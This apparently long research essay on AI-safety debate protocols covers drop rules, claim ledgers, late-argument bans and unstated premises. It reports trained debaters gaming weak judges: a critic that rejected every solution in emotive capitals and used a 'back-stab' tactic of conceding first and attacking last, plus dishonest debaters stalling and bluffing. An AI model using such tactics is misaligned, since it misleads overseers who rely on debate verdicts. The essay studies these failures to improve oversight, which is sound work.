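OpenAI's 2020 rules have the debaters do much of this work. Barnes and colleagues report that in the team's earlier free-text debates, judges struggled to track which questions and objections the debaters had addressed, and dishonest debaters took advantage. In a debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice varied in density. The dishonest debater stalled by asking what that meant, and added a new question.

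Under the structured rules, the proposer's case for the migration uses about 175 of the 250 characters allowed. The critic may object to one claim or to the structure of the whole argument. The proposer must then concede or challenge the objection about the empty table.

A challenge could make the whole debate depend on that objection, so a proposer whose answer doesn't depend on the rollback script should concede it. C3 then reads "the rollback script was tested, but only on an empty table". With nothing left in dispute, the judge decides whether the case still holds, so a debater can concede a point without conceding that it matters.

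When a debater challenges several objections, somebody has to choose which one to pursue. Barnes and colleagues had no settled rule for this and, to be conservative, let the malicious debater choose.

The explicit choice covers objections but not the original claims. No one has to address C1 or C2, and the judge accepts them on the assumption that there was no obvious objection to them. One remedy would be to make the critic mark every claim as accepted, disputed or unchecked. Marking four hundred claims would be tedious for a person, but a model could do it easily, and the judge would need to read only the disputed and unchecked ones. An "accepted" mark would still be informative only if the critic were penalized for accepting a false claim.

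*TumorBoard* (2026), a design for AI systems that advise on brain cancer, requires a specialist agent to respond when the critic challenges one of its claims. The specialist must offer new evidence, lower its confidence, revise the claim or request human review. However, the critic can still overlook a false claim.

Other setups discourage concessions. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the prompt forbids debaters to concede or abandon their assigned statement and makes winning their primary objective. They may still grant a minor point, but a ledger of such a debate would probably contain few concessions, so the judge would have to rely on which claims went unanswered.

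The 2020 format also never requires a complete ledger, because each round adds only the claims needed to pursue one objection. In a comment on *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, Ethan Elasky, a former student debater who now works on AI debate, explains that student debaters present their entire case in the constructives, while the theoretical versions of debate explore trees of argument that are often too large to write out. If AI debaters had to present their entire case, the method could handle only problems in MA instead of those in PSPACE. A full ledger therefore suits a question like the migration better than a proof of thousands of pages.

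Barnes and colleagues also found that the 250-character limit made it very difficult to refer precisely to an unfamiliar concept, and a dishonest debater could claim to have meant whatever was convenient. Their rules let debaters number a piece of text and cite it later by number, so the judge can at least be sure which words are in dispute.

### A clause in the judge's prompt

A simpler option is to let the debaters write freely and tell the judge how to treat dropped arguments. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) did this in 60 policy debates between pairs drawn from ten language models. Six AI judges (three models, each used twice) read every debate.

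The judges had to note any dropped arguments, which the prompt defines as "claims made but not responded to". For each one, they had to first assess its strength from its logic and evidence, "as if it had not been dropped", then consider whether the lack of a response would "significantly weaken the overall case of the side that dropped it", and explain why.

The instruction to assess the argument as if the other side had not dropped it rules out the strict version of the drop rule. A judge who followed this instruction in the migration debate would leave C2 at 0.7. On its own, the instruction would amount to the world universities' convention.

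The follow-up question gives silence some weight, but it is about the critic's case, not the truth of the claim. A judge could mark the critic down for ignoring the proposer's main technical point without ever asking whether the silence makes C2 more likely to be true. That is a sensible way to compare two performances, but an overseer needs to know whether a critic who knew that C2 was false would have let it pass.

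The clause also leaves most decisions about the ledger to the judge. It doesn't set a deadline, define what counts as a response, or specify how much a failure to respond should matter. Another part of the prompt requires at least one sentence about every speech so that no argument goes unaddressed, but it lets the judge cover several minor arguments in one sentence, so a judge can comply without checking each claim.

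The debaters received a stricter rule than the judge did. Their prompt reads "Dropped arguments are considered conceded" and includes a warning that the judge will discount late replies to early arguments. A debater who believes this has more reason to reply, so its failure to reply is more informative than the judge's instructions suggest. The mismatch would not last in debate training, because debaters would learn from the verdicts how judges actually treat dropped arguments.

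The six judges were unanimous in only 23 of the 60 debates and split evenly in seven. They also favoured the side opposing the motion 72% of the time, although Prasad and Nguyen had designed the topics to be balanced. The pair did not base their main findings on these verdicts. The prompt contained dozens of other instructions, so we can't tell from the results whether the clause on dropped arguments helped.

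Some evidence suggests that the wording of a judge's prompt matters less for debates than for other formats. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) removed four blocks of instructions, including some that urged scepticism, and compared the judges' macro-F1. (F1 is a score of up to 1 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and macro-F1 averages it over the categories.) For a judge with 122 billion parameters, the score on full debates changed by 0.002. For a judge with 35 billion, the sceptical wording substantially lowered scores when a single speaker argued for an answer, but scores on debates changed by at most 0.014. A clause about dropped arguments might have a larger effect than a general call for scepticism, but a developer should test the judge with and without the clause before assuming so.

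A clause for the weighted rule might read as follows:

> For each claim marked "dropped", take the odds you gave it when the proposer made it and multiply them by the figure given. Never treat the claim as certain. Leave its odds unchanged if the critic had no chance to reply, said it did not know, or has already defeated the answer on another point. Then decide separately whether the answer depends on the claim.

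The clause assumes that the developer has measured the figure and that somebody has already marked the claims.

### A separate ledger keeper

A second model could mark which claims were answered before the judge sees the debate. *ActReview* has a prompt for nearly the same task. Given a list of weaknesses from a peer review, the model finds the shortest passage of the authors' rebuttal that directly addresses each one, or writes "No Response" if there is none. It also gives a confidence for each match. On the migration debate, it should pair C3 with the point about the empty table and return "No Response" for C1 and C2. The judge could then reread the debate only where the confidence was low.

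*Beyond Natural Language* (2026) goes further and represents a scientific paper, its reviews and the authors' rebuttal as three programs that software can check. It produces a table that tracks the status of three claims from round to round, and readers can inspect the arguments responsible for each status. The rebuttal restores one claim that the reviewers had attacked. Another claim, about measurement, ends up as "conceded", and the rebuttal adds no defence of it. A ledger that feeds a drop rule should use "conceded" only for express agreement.

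The ledger can also record how claims depend on one another. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026), each claim lists the assumptions, evidence and other claims it builds on, and retracting it affects everything that depends on it. In the migration debate, C2 is about "such a column", so it helps the proposer only if C1 is true. If the critic showed that the default was a random value for each row instead of a constant, C2 would still be true of PostgreSQL but would no longer support the answer. The same paper also keeps a list of uncertainties for disputes that end without a verdict, so that they stay on the record.

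Once the ledger is complete, ordinary software can apply a rule to it. *Rashomon Memory* (2026) does this with Dung's procedure for working out which arguments survive. The procedure always gives the same result for a given set of attacks. But a language model decides which arguments attack which, and the paper treats how reliably it does this as an open empirical question.

Applying the procedure mechanically to the migration ledger gives a silly result. The proposer's remark that the script is three lines long came last, so nothing attacks it. The software therefore accepts the remark, rejects the critic's objection and reinstates C3. The "no reply due" mark is meant to prevent this by sending the remark to the judge to assess on its merits.

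A ledger should also have a mark for replies the software couldn't read. If it recorded them as silence, the judge would credit a claim as dropped because of a formatting error. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of AI judges debated their verdicts. When the software couldn't read a judge's first verdict, it entered option A, and when it couldn't read a later one, it kept the previous verdict. Accuracy rose by as much as 0.317 in some pairings, but the software saved neither the original responses nor a record of the failures, so nobody can tell how many of the recorded verdicts were defaults.

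### How well do models keep track?

The published tests below measure skills similar to those a ledger keeper needs, but none measures how often a model correctly identifies an unanswered claim in a long debate.

In *Who Argues What?*, La Cava, Monea and Greco (2026) fine-tuned small models (7 to 8 billion parameters) on 44 televised debates from American presidential campaigns to split speeches into claims and premises. The best model scored an F1 of 0.745 for finding where claims and premises begin and end, and 0.584 when it also had to tell the two apart. Finding the beginnings was the hardest part. When the models worked on one turn at a time, the best one reproduced the speaker's words exactly in about 96% of turns. In a preliminary test with several turns at once, every score fell and the models often altered the text. A ledger keeper should therefore probably process each turn as it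 arrives, although larger models may handle long inputs better.

Matching is harder to assess because people disagree about it. In *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026) took 481 pairs of arguments from European Parliament debates. Experts in EU politics labelled whether one argument in each pair attacked the other, supported it or did neither, and their overall agreement was 76.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the final labels 74% of the time with no training examples, and the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 matched them 68% of the time. Stronger models have appeared since, but a better model can't remove all the doubt about whether one argument answers another if experts disagree about a quarter of the cases.

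Recognizing evasive answers looks somewhat easier. Systems in the presidential interview competition had to sort answers into clear replies, ambivalent replies and clear non-replies. *CSE-UOI at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) reports a best macro-F1 of 0.89 and a median of 0.72 over 41 submissions. But those systems were given one question with one answer, while a debate ledger keeper has to find the answer in a speech.

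AI judges can also have trouble with longer debates. *MADRAG* (2026) has an advocate and a sceptic argue about the quality of a student essay before an AI judge grades it. A second round of argument sharply reduced the judge's agreement with human graders. *DebateBench* (Tiwari, Seth and colleagues, 2025) gave models transcripts of student debates that averaged 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The models struggled to reproduce the official scores and rankings, but they included GPT-4o and o1, which are now old. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) found that some models rated speeches about as consistently as people did, but each speech stood alone, with no opponent to answer.

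The case for keeping notes speech by speech rests partly on *Debatrix* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4, reading a whole four-team debate at once, named a winning team 35% of the time. A system built on the weaker ChatGPT, which analysed each speech in turn and judged from its notes, did so 52% of the time. When that system reread the earlier speeches in full instead of its notes, its accuracy was 36% and it often failed to produce a verdict. These figures are less impressive than they look, because there were only 22 debates and 16 of them had two winners out of four teams. Random guessing would have been right 43% of the time, and always picking the opening opposition team would have been right 73% of the time.

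Even a modest error rate in the ledger weakens the drop rule. Suppose the ledger keeper misses one objection in ten and records those claims as dropped. With the critic from the migration example, the ledger would list as dropped 64% of true claims (the 60% the critic passed over, plus a tenth of the other 40%) and 19% of false ones. The likelihood ratio would fall from 6 to about 3.4. If the keeper missed one objection in four, it would fall to about 2.2. The effect would be worse under the strict rule, because the judge would treat a disputed claim as certain whenever the keeper missed an objection to it.

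The opposite mistake, marking C1 as answered when the critic didn't answer it, does less harm because the judge only examines a claim it could have skipped. So a keeper in doubt should mark a claim as answered. The debaters can also correct the ledger before the verdict, since the critic gains by pointing out an objection that the keeper missed, and the proposer gains by pointing out a drop. Each would have to quote the passage it relied on, and software could check that the quote appears in the transcript.

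## Can a judge refuse arguments that arrive too late?

A ledger keeper marks a claim as dropped when the critic doesn't answer it in the critic's next turn. But if the critic can still object later, it may just be waiting. Suppose the migration debate had a fourth turn, and the critic knew that the database ran PostgreSQL 10, where adding the column means rewriting the whole table. If the critic says so in turn 2, the proposer can reply, perhaps that the team will upgrade the database first, but if the critic waits until turn 4, the proposer has no chance to reply. A critic that saved all its objections for its last turn would be silent in turn 2 about true and false claims alike, so the judge could learn nothing from its silence.

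Without a new-argument ban, a judge who followed the drop rule literally would also have to accept whatever the critic said in turn 4. The ledger's "no reply due" mark prevents that, but the judge still has to assess the critic's argument after hearing only one side.

How strictly the judge must enforce the ban depends on whether the critic is holding back a real flaw or a bluff. Suppose a real flaw would persuade the judge 70% of the time if the proposer could reply and 85% of the time if it couldn't. If the judge disregards a fraction r of late arguments, waiting succeeds with probability 0.85(1 − r). That is below 0.70 once r exceeds about 0.18, so disregarding one late argument in five is enough to make the critic raise the flaw early. Now suppose a bluff would succeed 10% of the time if the proposer could reply and 60% if it couldn't. The critic does better by waiting unless 0.60(1 −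 r) is below 0.10, which requires the judge to disregard more than five late arguments in six. A loosely enforced ban would therefore lead critics to raise real flaws early, but they would still save bluffs until the proposer can't reply.

### How much is the last word worth?

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, worked this out for a simple model. Each debater gives a numerical answer, then they take turns revealing one true fact about the world. The judge can take in only a limited number of facts, and then forms an estimate. The debater whose answer is closer to that estimate wins by however much closer it is.

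One debater wants a high estimate and the other wants a low one. Let L be the final estimate under best play when the debater who wants it high goes first, and H the estimate when that debater goes second. H is never smaller than L, because the second debater can adapt to what the first has just revealed. Kovařík and Carey show that when the order is chosen at random, every answer between L and H is optimal. The truth must be at least (H − L)/2 away from one end of that range, so the worst optimal answer is wrong by at least that much. They suggest a practical test based on this result, which is to reverse the speaking order and see how much the debaters' scores change. If they change a lot, the debate is probably doing a poor job of finding the truth.

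In their most extreme example, the last speaker decides the outcome. In one version, the judge must decide whether an odd number of switches on a long panel are on. The judge assumes that each switch is almost certainly off, but all of them are on. Every time a debater reveals that another switch is on, the judge's answer flips. The last speaker can either reveal one more switch or mention something irrelevant, whichever leaves the judge agreeing with them. Nobody has lied, so penalties for lying wouldn't help. Banning new switches in the last turn wouldn't help either, because the advantage would pass to whoever spoke in the turn before. Such a ban is useful only if the other side can still reply after the last turn in which new arguments are allowed.

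In the model, the order makes no difference when each fact is independent evidence for one side or the other, as in a list of pros and cons. Each debater then reveals its strongest facts.

Experiments don't show a consistent advantage for the last speaker. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) reports that taking turns favoured the second debater. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found no significant difference between debates where the debaters took turns and those where they wrote simultaneously. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges were right 63% of the time when the side defending the truth spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

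Some of these differences may come from the order in which judges read the arguments. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the researchers showed AI judges the same debates in both orders. In one set-up, a judge based on Gemma was right 77.0% of the time before the debate. Its accuracy rose to 94.8% when the argument for the correct statement came first and fell to 29.3% when it came second. A developer can deal with that bias by showing the judge both orders, but that doesn't give anyone a chance to answer a late argument. A debater trained against the judge for thousands of games, as none of these were, will also learn to use whatever advantage its position offers.

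### The critic that agreed first and attacked last

In July 2026, Lennie Wells and colleagues described such a case. They had trained debaters at MATS, a research training programme, on harder problems from a competition mathematics set. The debaters were two copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model, and the main judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The proposer wrote a solution, the critic criticized it, and the judge decided whether the solution was valid. Neither debater was assigned an answer to defend.

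The team trained one pair on a two-turn version, with only a proposal and a critique. The four-turn version added a rebuttal by the proposer and a final response by the critic. For comparison, they trained a proposer with no critic, which they expected to do worst, and one rewarded directly for correct answers, which they expected to do best.

The proposals improved in every run. On held-out questions, both debate versions fell between the two comparison runs, as the team had hoped. When Qwen3-30B-A3B itself was the judge, the methods differed little, because that judge could tell right from wrong solutions almost perfectly at the start.

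But the Llama judge became less accurate. In the four-turn version, its share of correct verdicts fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The stronger judge declined in the same way, but more slowly and less severely. The team read the transcripts and found that the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. In the four-turn version, it used what they called the back-stab strategy, first writing that "the proposal appears correct" and then, in its final turn, that "the proposal is INCORRECT".

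The proposals probably kept improving because a correct solution still had a better chance of winning than a wrong one. If the judge rejects 80% of correct solutions and 95% of wrong ones, a correct solution wins four times as often as a wrong one.

Wells and colleagues blame the game's rules, under which the critic gains only by getting the solution rejected, has no incentive to be honest, and speaks last in both versions. They describe the results as preliminary, noting that they used a single random seed and put more effort into the debaters' prompts than into those for the comparison run without a critic. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind paper on training with an AI judge, add that the Qwen model had almost mastered the problems before training began. They think this is why Wells's team limited the model's reasoning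 to 768 tokens, which makes the experiment less like the training of a frontier model.

### What the two rules would have done

In a four-turn debate where the solution is correct, a critic using the back-stab strategy agrees with the solution in turn 2. This concedes the solution, which is stronger than leaving it unanswered. The proposer then has nothing to rebut in turn 3. The critic attacks in turn 4, and the proposer cannot reply because the debate is over.

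The drop rule alone would leave the judge with a contradiction, because the critic has conceded that the solution is right and the proposer has not answered the claim that it is wrong. With the "no reply due" mark, the judge would assess the attack on its merits, which the Llama judge already did poorly.

Under the ban, the judge disregards the critic's attack and accepts the solution, because the critic could have made the attack in turn 2 and nothing in turn 3 prompted it. It would be safer for the ledger keeper to remove the attack before the judge reads the debate, since a judge that is swayed by capital letters may not be good at ignoring them when told to.

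But the ban also blocks late arguments when the solution is wrong. A critic might honestly agree in turn 2 and notice a fatal error in turn 4. An overseer who is about to use the answer would much rather hear about the error, even if the critic would deserve to lose a tournament for being slow. During training, the judge can ignore late arguments when assigning reward, which should teach the critic to look harder the first time. When someone is relying on the answer, the ledger should keep a late argument and mark it as unexamined, so that the overseer can check it or let the debate continue.

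The ban also wouldn't stop the critic from bluffing. After more training, the critic would presumably make its harsh attack in turn 2. That is an improvement, because the proposer can ask which step is wrong and the judge can see whether the critic names one. But the critic can still respond to the rebuttal in turn 4, as emphatically as it likes. In the two-turn version, the ban would change nothing, because the critic speaks only once, at the end, and has no earlier chance to make its argument.

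### What can student debate teach?

In May 2026, a former high-school debater responded on the forum LessWrong to the project Wells and colleagues had presented earlier that year. The post, *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, points out that policy debate already deals with critics who save their best point for the end, by banning new arguments in rebuttals and giving the affirmative the last word. It also recommends cross-examination and rerunning debates with the sides swapped.

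David Africa, who won a major parliamentary debating tournament and chaired its final as a judge the following year, was unconvinced. He replied that student formats reveal more about how AI debate might fail than about its potential. Student debaters learn to speak very fast and to misuse phrases such as "structural reasons" because judges reward it, and he had seen something similar in his experiments with models. He also thought that extra roles and rules would need a good justification, because they would make debates harder to analyse mathematically and might weaken the benefit of having a model play against itself.

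Ethan Elasky largely agreed with Africa. He wrote that the two American formats in which students compete hardest have turned into games in which teams often don't debate the set topic. The post's author accepted that debaters training against themselves might drift off course, and suggested comparing the structured format with a simpler one. The author also thought that when a rule produces new tricks, it may be better to refine the rule than to abandon it.

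Africa's warning is a good reason to expect models to game a ban on new arguments. Most obviously, a model could open with a vague objection to everything ("several steps lack justification") and fill in the details at the end, presenting them as a development of a point already in the debate. The migration ledger's requirement that a reply identify a claim and give a reason to doubt it would prevent the crudest version of this. I think the ban is still worth testing, because the back-stab strategy is a failure that has actually happened and student debaters have a rule against it.

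### Three hard cases for Elasky's wording

Under Elasky's wording of the ban, each side should lay out its complete case, and any argument after that must be "made directly in response to a new development". A critic could not wait until its last speech to claim that some step ruins the whole proof if it could have contested that step earlier. Developers could write this rule into the judge's prompt or train the judge to enforce it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about the DeepMind paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton also suggest that rules in the judge's prompt might reduce bluffing in later turns, but they had not tried it.

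The migration debate shows where such a rule is hard to apply. In turn 3, for example, the proposer adds new evidence for an old claim, quoting the PostgreSQL documentation in support of C2, which the critic never contested. Nothing new prompted the quotation, so under Elasky's wording it comes too late. Schumacher's guidance for student debaters is more lenient, especially if the other team has asked for further evidence. The lenient approach is fine for a quotation that software can look up, but riskier for evidence that nobody can check.

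Suppose that instead of remarking that the rollback script is only three lines long, the proposer says, "The team also tested it on a full copy of the database on Tuesday." This directly answers the critic's objection about the empty table, so Elasky's wording allows it. It could also decide the debate, and the critic may have no turn left to ask for the test log. Barring the answer because a complete opening would have described the test would also bar most good answers, since no opening can anticipate every objection. A sensible judge would admit the statement but give it no credit for going unanswered.

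A critic may also raise a new reason against an old claim. Suppose the critic has already objected that the team tested the script only on an empty table, and in turn 4 it adds that the script deletes the wrong column. Both points count against C3, so a judge who asks only whether C3 is already in dispute will admit the second one. A judge who follows Elasky's wording will instead ask whether the critic could have made the point in turn 2. The point is late if the critic had the script all along, but it is a response to a new development if the proposer first quoted the three lines in turn 3. The ledger therefore needs to record when each piece of information became available to each debater, as well as when each claim entered the debate. This is easy if the debaters work from a fixed set of files, but harder if the critic claims to have only just worked something out.

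A reply to a reply is the most difficult case, because every reply introduces something new. If the proposer says that the script is only three lines long, the critic may answer that one of those lines deletes the table. That reply is fair and improves the debate. But the critic could also use the remark as an excuse to say, "The script is short because it ignores the second column that the migration adds." This is really an attack on C1, the claim that there was only one column, which the critic could have contested in turn 2.

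For debates that narrow to one point at a time, Elasky suggests requiring each argument to contest the latest claim itself, rather than undermine it by attacking an earlier claim. Under this rule, the critic may dispute that the script is three lines long, or that its length is a reason to trust it, but may not reopen C1. A judge can apply the rule without knowing anything about databases. The drawback, again, is that the migration may really add a second column.

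This wording stops the critic from opening a new line of attack in its final speech, which was most of what went wrong in the four-turn transcripts. But even if the judge enforces it perfectly, the last speaker can still say something new in reply to the previous speech, and the other side has no turn left to answer it.

### The price of a complete opening

Elasky's rule works only if each side has to present its whole case at the start. Otherwise, a proposer could open with one sentence and bring in the rest later as "responses". This requirement suits student debaters, whose cases fit into eight minutes, but it is burdensome in AI debate.

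The debate about counting the primes below one million shows how long a complete opening can be. By the time the debate has narrowed to a single number, the proposer has stated about forty counts. A complete opening would have to give the count for every range the critic might ask about, which is about two million counts. Each doubling of the range adds one round to the debate and doubles the length of the complete opening. For the primes below a million million million, the debate takes sixty rounds, but nobody could write out the complete opening.

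In 2020, a commenter on the *Debate update* by Barnes and Christiano proposed something close to Elasky's rule. Each debater would write out a detailed argument in language the judge understands, and the other could quote passages from it and demand support for them. Barnes replied that this works only when the argument is short enough to write down. This is why a complete opening limits debate to problems in MA instead of PSPACE. She still called the proposal "close to how I imagine we'd actually run debate in practice".

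Requiring a complete opening may sacrifice less than it seems to. The result for PSPACE assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the honest debater's computing power is limited, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA anyway, because a dishonest debater can build a huge argument whose flaw nobody can find. On that view, the requirement mostly excludes arguments that nobody should have trusted. The protocols in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* are an exception, but only for problems with a suitable structure.

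For answers with up to a few hundred claims, such as the migration plan, I would accept this drawback. For a long proof, the developer can keep the narrowing format and use only the rule that each new argument must contest the latest claim. The proposer then never has to write out the branches that the critic doesn't ask about, but the judge can't treat those branches as dropped, because they were never in the debate.

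### Other ways to deal with the last word

Wells and colleagues suggest that both debaters could write their final statements simultaneously. Neither could then tailor its closing to the other's. Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI had already made every move simultaneous in 2019. They mention a worry about first- and last-mover advantages, and wanted both sides to have the same chances to build and attack. But as Elasky points out, both debaters can still save their best arguments for the end, and the judge still has to read one statement after the other. The critic in the four-turn transcripts would lose little, because its final attack hardly depended on what the proposer had written.

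There is also a theoretical cost. Glazer and Rubinstein (2000), in *Debates and Decisions*, imagine a listener who must decide between two options on the basis of five facts, each favouring one of them. The listener wants to side with the majority but has time to hear only two facts. Of the 32 possible combinations, the best rule for hearing one speaker gets four wrong. The best rule for simultaneous statements does worse, with an expected total of five errors. Letting one debater speak and the other reply beats both. With a reply, the listener can insist on a particular kind of counterargument, and learns something when the second debater can't produce it. This is the same benefit that a judge hopes to get from a dropped claim, and simultaneous closings give it up. (Glazer and Rubinstein's debaters can't lie, so their result doesn't show which format is better at exposing a bluff.)

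Wells and colleagues also suggest penalizing spurious critiques, which addresses the problem more directly. The critic would lose a large part of its score if the proposer could show that a criticism was baseless. If a bluff convinces the judge 60% of the time and the proposer exposes it 20% of the time, the penalty has to be more than three times the reward for winning to make bluffing lose points on average. The proposer would need a turn after the critic's last one to expose a bluff. Someone would also have to rule on whether the criticism was baseless, which is a problem if it's the same judge who believed it. A large penalty would also make a cautious critic withhold real objections that are hard to explain, so its silence would be weaker evidence.

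Brown-Cohen and Kenton doubt that the critic needs to be honest. They compare it to a motivated defence attorney, whose job is to find the best case against the solution whether or not the solution is right. Developers keep only the proposer's first answer after training, so the critic may lie as long as those answers get better. This is a reasonable view of training, but it is hard to combine with the drop rule, because an attorney who contests everything leaves no claim unanswered. They also attribute the critic's advantage to seeing the solution before choosing an attack, and restricting closing turns would not change that.

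Policy debate handles this by reversing the order so that the proposer speaks last. Results for this in training are mixed. Kenton and colleagues found that adding a final rebuttal by the proposer helped a deliberately weakened judge but not their standard one. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that imitated training by generating many answers and selecting those the judge preferred, found in 2026 that a rebuttal improved accuracy on programming problems and visual puzzles but reduced it on formal proofs. Giving the proposer the last word also shifts the likely mistake from rejecting correct answers to accepting wrong ones. If one side must have the advantage, I would give it to the critic, because an overseer can usually ask again after a wrongful rejection.

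The most promising alternative is to leave the end of the debate open. Elasky would do this with Barnes and Christiano's recursion payments, which let a debater give up a small part of its score for another round on a disputed point. Suppose the critic's late attack has cut the proposer's chance of winning to 20%. The proposer can give up five percentage points for a round in which to ask which step is wrong. If the critic can't name one and the proposer's chance rises to 60%, the proposer has gained far more than it gave up. A critic that expects this has much less to gain from waiting, because it can't know in advance which turn will be the last.

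Charging points for extra rounds has weaknesses too. A critic could keep bluffing, and the proposer would lose five points answering each bluff unless the developer refunds whoever wins the extra round. Training also requires a limit on the debate's length, and a debater that knows the limit can save its best argument for the last round. An extra round is worth the points only if the judge can tell a critic that names a faulty step from one that merely insists there is one, and the Llama judge might not have been able to.

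A judge who wants to use the drop rule, though, can learn more from a critic's silence if debaters can give up points for another round than if late arguments are banned. Under the ban, the critic may have stayed silent because it thought of its objection too late. If it could have given up five points for another round and chose not to, the judge knows that it didn't expect the objection to be worth that much.

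## What is conceded when a premise was never stated?

A critic will give up five points only to pursue an objection it has thought of, and it is especially likely to overlook objections to premises the proposer never stated. In the migration debate, C2 (that PostgreSQL adds the column without rewriting the table) supports the proposer's answer only if the server runs version 11 or later. Nobody mentioned versions, so the claim ledger has no entry for that premise. The judge has to decide whether the critic, by dropping C2, also conceded that the server runs version 11 or later.

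### Aristotle's athlete

Logicians call an argument with an unstated premise an enthymeme. Aristotle's example is about an athlete named Doreius. To show that Doreius has won a contest whose prize is a crown, a speaker only has to say that he won at the Olympics. The listeners already know that the Olympics award a crown, so they add that premise themselves.

Most arguments have gaps of this kind. Hitchcock, in *The Problem of Missing Premises*, cites samples in which the conclusion followed logically from the stated premises in only 6% of arguments from scholarly books and 7.7% of arguments from callers to radio shows. A judge who rejected every argument with a gap would reject nearly all of them. The proposer in the migration debate may have left the premise out for the reason Aristotle gives, that the audience can supply it. PostgreSQL's developers stopped supporting version 10 in 2022,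 so most people planning a migration today would assume a newer version.

It is often unclear which premise is missing. Even the argument about Doreius can be completed in two ways. The listener might add that the Olympics award a crown, or only that every Olympic winner has won a crown somewhere. The second could be true even if the Olympics gave no crowns, as long as athletes had to win one elsewhere before entering.

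Hitchcock's other examples show that the choice of missing premise can decide whether an argument looks sensible. Some people argue that marijuana should be legal because it is no more dangerous than alcohol, which is legal. If the missing premise is that any two things should have the same legal status when one is no more dangerous than the other, a critic can reply that driving is no more dangerous than cycling, which doesn't require a licence. It seems fairer to supply a premise about recreational drugs only. In 1985 Hitchcock proposed attributing the most general premise that is plausible in the context. The least a critic could attribute is "if the stated premises are true, so is the conclusion". According to a paper in *ISSA Proceedings 2010*, the argumentation theorists Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst reject that minimum in favour of a more informative "pragmatic optimum".

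For the migration, the bare minimum would be "if C1 and C2 are true, the migration can run without downtime", which doesn't help the critic see what to check. The most general premise, that every PostgreSQL server adds such columns without a rewrite, is false, and the proposer might fairly deny having assumed it. "The server runs version 11 or later" is the most useful because somebody can check it. But the argument also needs the premise that no long-running query will be using the table. Even on those versions, PostgreSQL has to lock the table briefly to add the column. If a long-running query is using the table, the command waits for it, and other users' queries queue up behind the command.

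### How charitable should the judge be?

Textbooks recommend the principle of charity, which is to interpret an unclear argument as a strong one when the wording allows it. A charitable judge would assume that the server runs version 11 or later, because that makes the proposer's argument work. If the server runs version 10, the judge will have supplied a false premise.

Jacquette (1996) holds that charity is justified only if people who leave premises out are usually able to give good arguments and intend to. That is a reasonable assumption about a colleague, but a much less reasonable one about a model that has learned to win by playing thousands of games.

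In *Avoiding Toxic Charity in Argumentation*, Stevens distinguishes "egocentric" charity, where a reader looks for the version of an argument that they find strongest, from "emic" charity, where they look for what made it seem strong to the person who gave it. A judge who has only ever used recent versions of PostgreSQL might supply the version premise out of egocentric charity, without any evidence that the proposer had thought about versions. A critic rewarded only for winning has no reason to be charitable, and Stevens points out that charity is awkward for an opponent anyway, who has to help an argument while resisting it.

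How generous a reader should be also depends on their purpose. *A Dialogic Exercise* contrasts a reader who wants to know whether a conclusion is true with one who wants to know whether a particular arguer has supported it. The first reader can add any premises and evidence that improve the case. An overseer deciding whether to run a migration wants to know the truth, so they may as well add the version premise, but they then have to find out whether it is true.

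Hitchcock's more basic objection is that usually no premise is missing. Someone who thinks "today is Monday, so tomorrow is Tuesday" isn't aware of leaving anything out, and can't be leaving it for an audience to supply, since they are talking to themselves. He would rather ask whether the step from premises to conclusion has counterexamples, including hypothetical ones. A judge can apply this test without guessing what the proposer had in mind, by looking for a server on which C1 and C2 are true but the migration still causes downtime. A server running version 10 is one example, but the judge or the critic has to know enough about PostgreSQL to think of it.

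Scholars also disagree about whether Aristotle considered an enthymeme a proper deduction or a looser inference, whose conclusion may follow only for the most part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out this dispute in *The Thesis that Enthymemes are Relaxed Inferences*. Walton and Macagno (2009), in *Enthymemes, Argumentation Schemes and Topics*, favour reading enthymemes as defeasible arguments, which hold until someone produces an exception.

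The disagreement matters for the drop rule because it affects who should have mentioned versions. If the proposer was offering a deduction, it should have stated the missing premise. If the proposer only meant that PostgreSQL normally adds such a column without a rewrite, version 10 is an exception that the critic should have raised.

### Three readings of the dropped C2

The judge could read the critic's silence about C2 in three ways. On the literal reading, the critic has conceded only the sentence itself. On the inclusive reading, it has also conceded everything the sentence needs to support the answer. On the conditional reading, the judge credits C2 only on condition that the unstated premise is true. The table shows what happens under a strict drop rule if the server runs version 10 and nobody mentions it.

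| Reading | What the judge records | Result on version 10 | Who gains from vagueness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | PostgreSQL adds such a column without rewriting the table | Depends on whether the judge asks about the version | The critic |
| Inclusive | The same, and this server runs a version that does so | The judge accepts the answer, and the migration causes downtime | The proposer |
| Conditional | The same sentence, if the server runs version 11 or later | The overseer checks the version and doesn't run the migration | Neither, if the condition is specific |

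A judge can easily misapply the literal reading, even though it sounds the safest. If the judge looks up C2 in the current PostgreSQL manual, the manual will confirm it, because the manual describes the current version. A judge who has never heard of the change in version 11 will then assume that C2 applies to this server, which the judge would also have assumed under the inclusive reading.

If the judge does apply the literal reading carefully, the critic can exploit it by leaving every sentence unchallenged and then saying that none of them shows this migration is safe. The critic can always find some premise that the proposer didn't state, such as the one about long-running queries. An honest proposer would have to keep adding premises until its case was too long to read.

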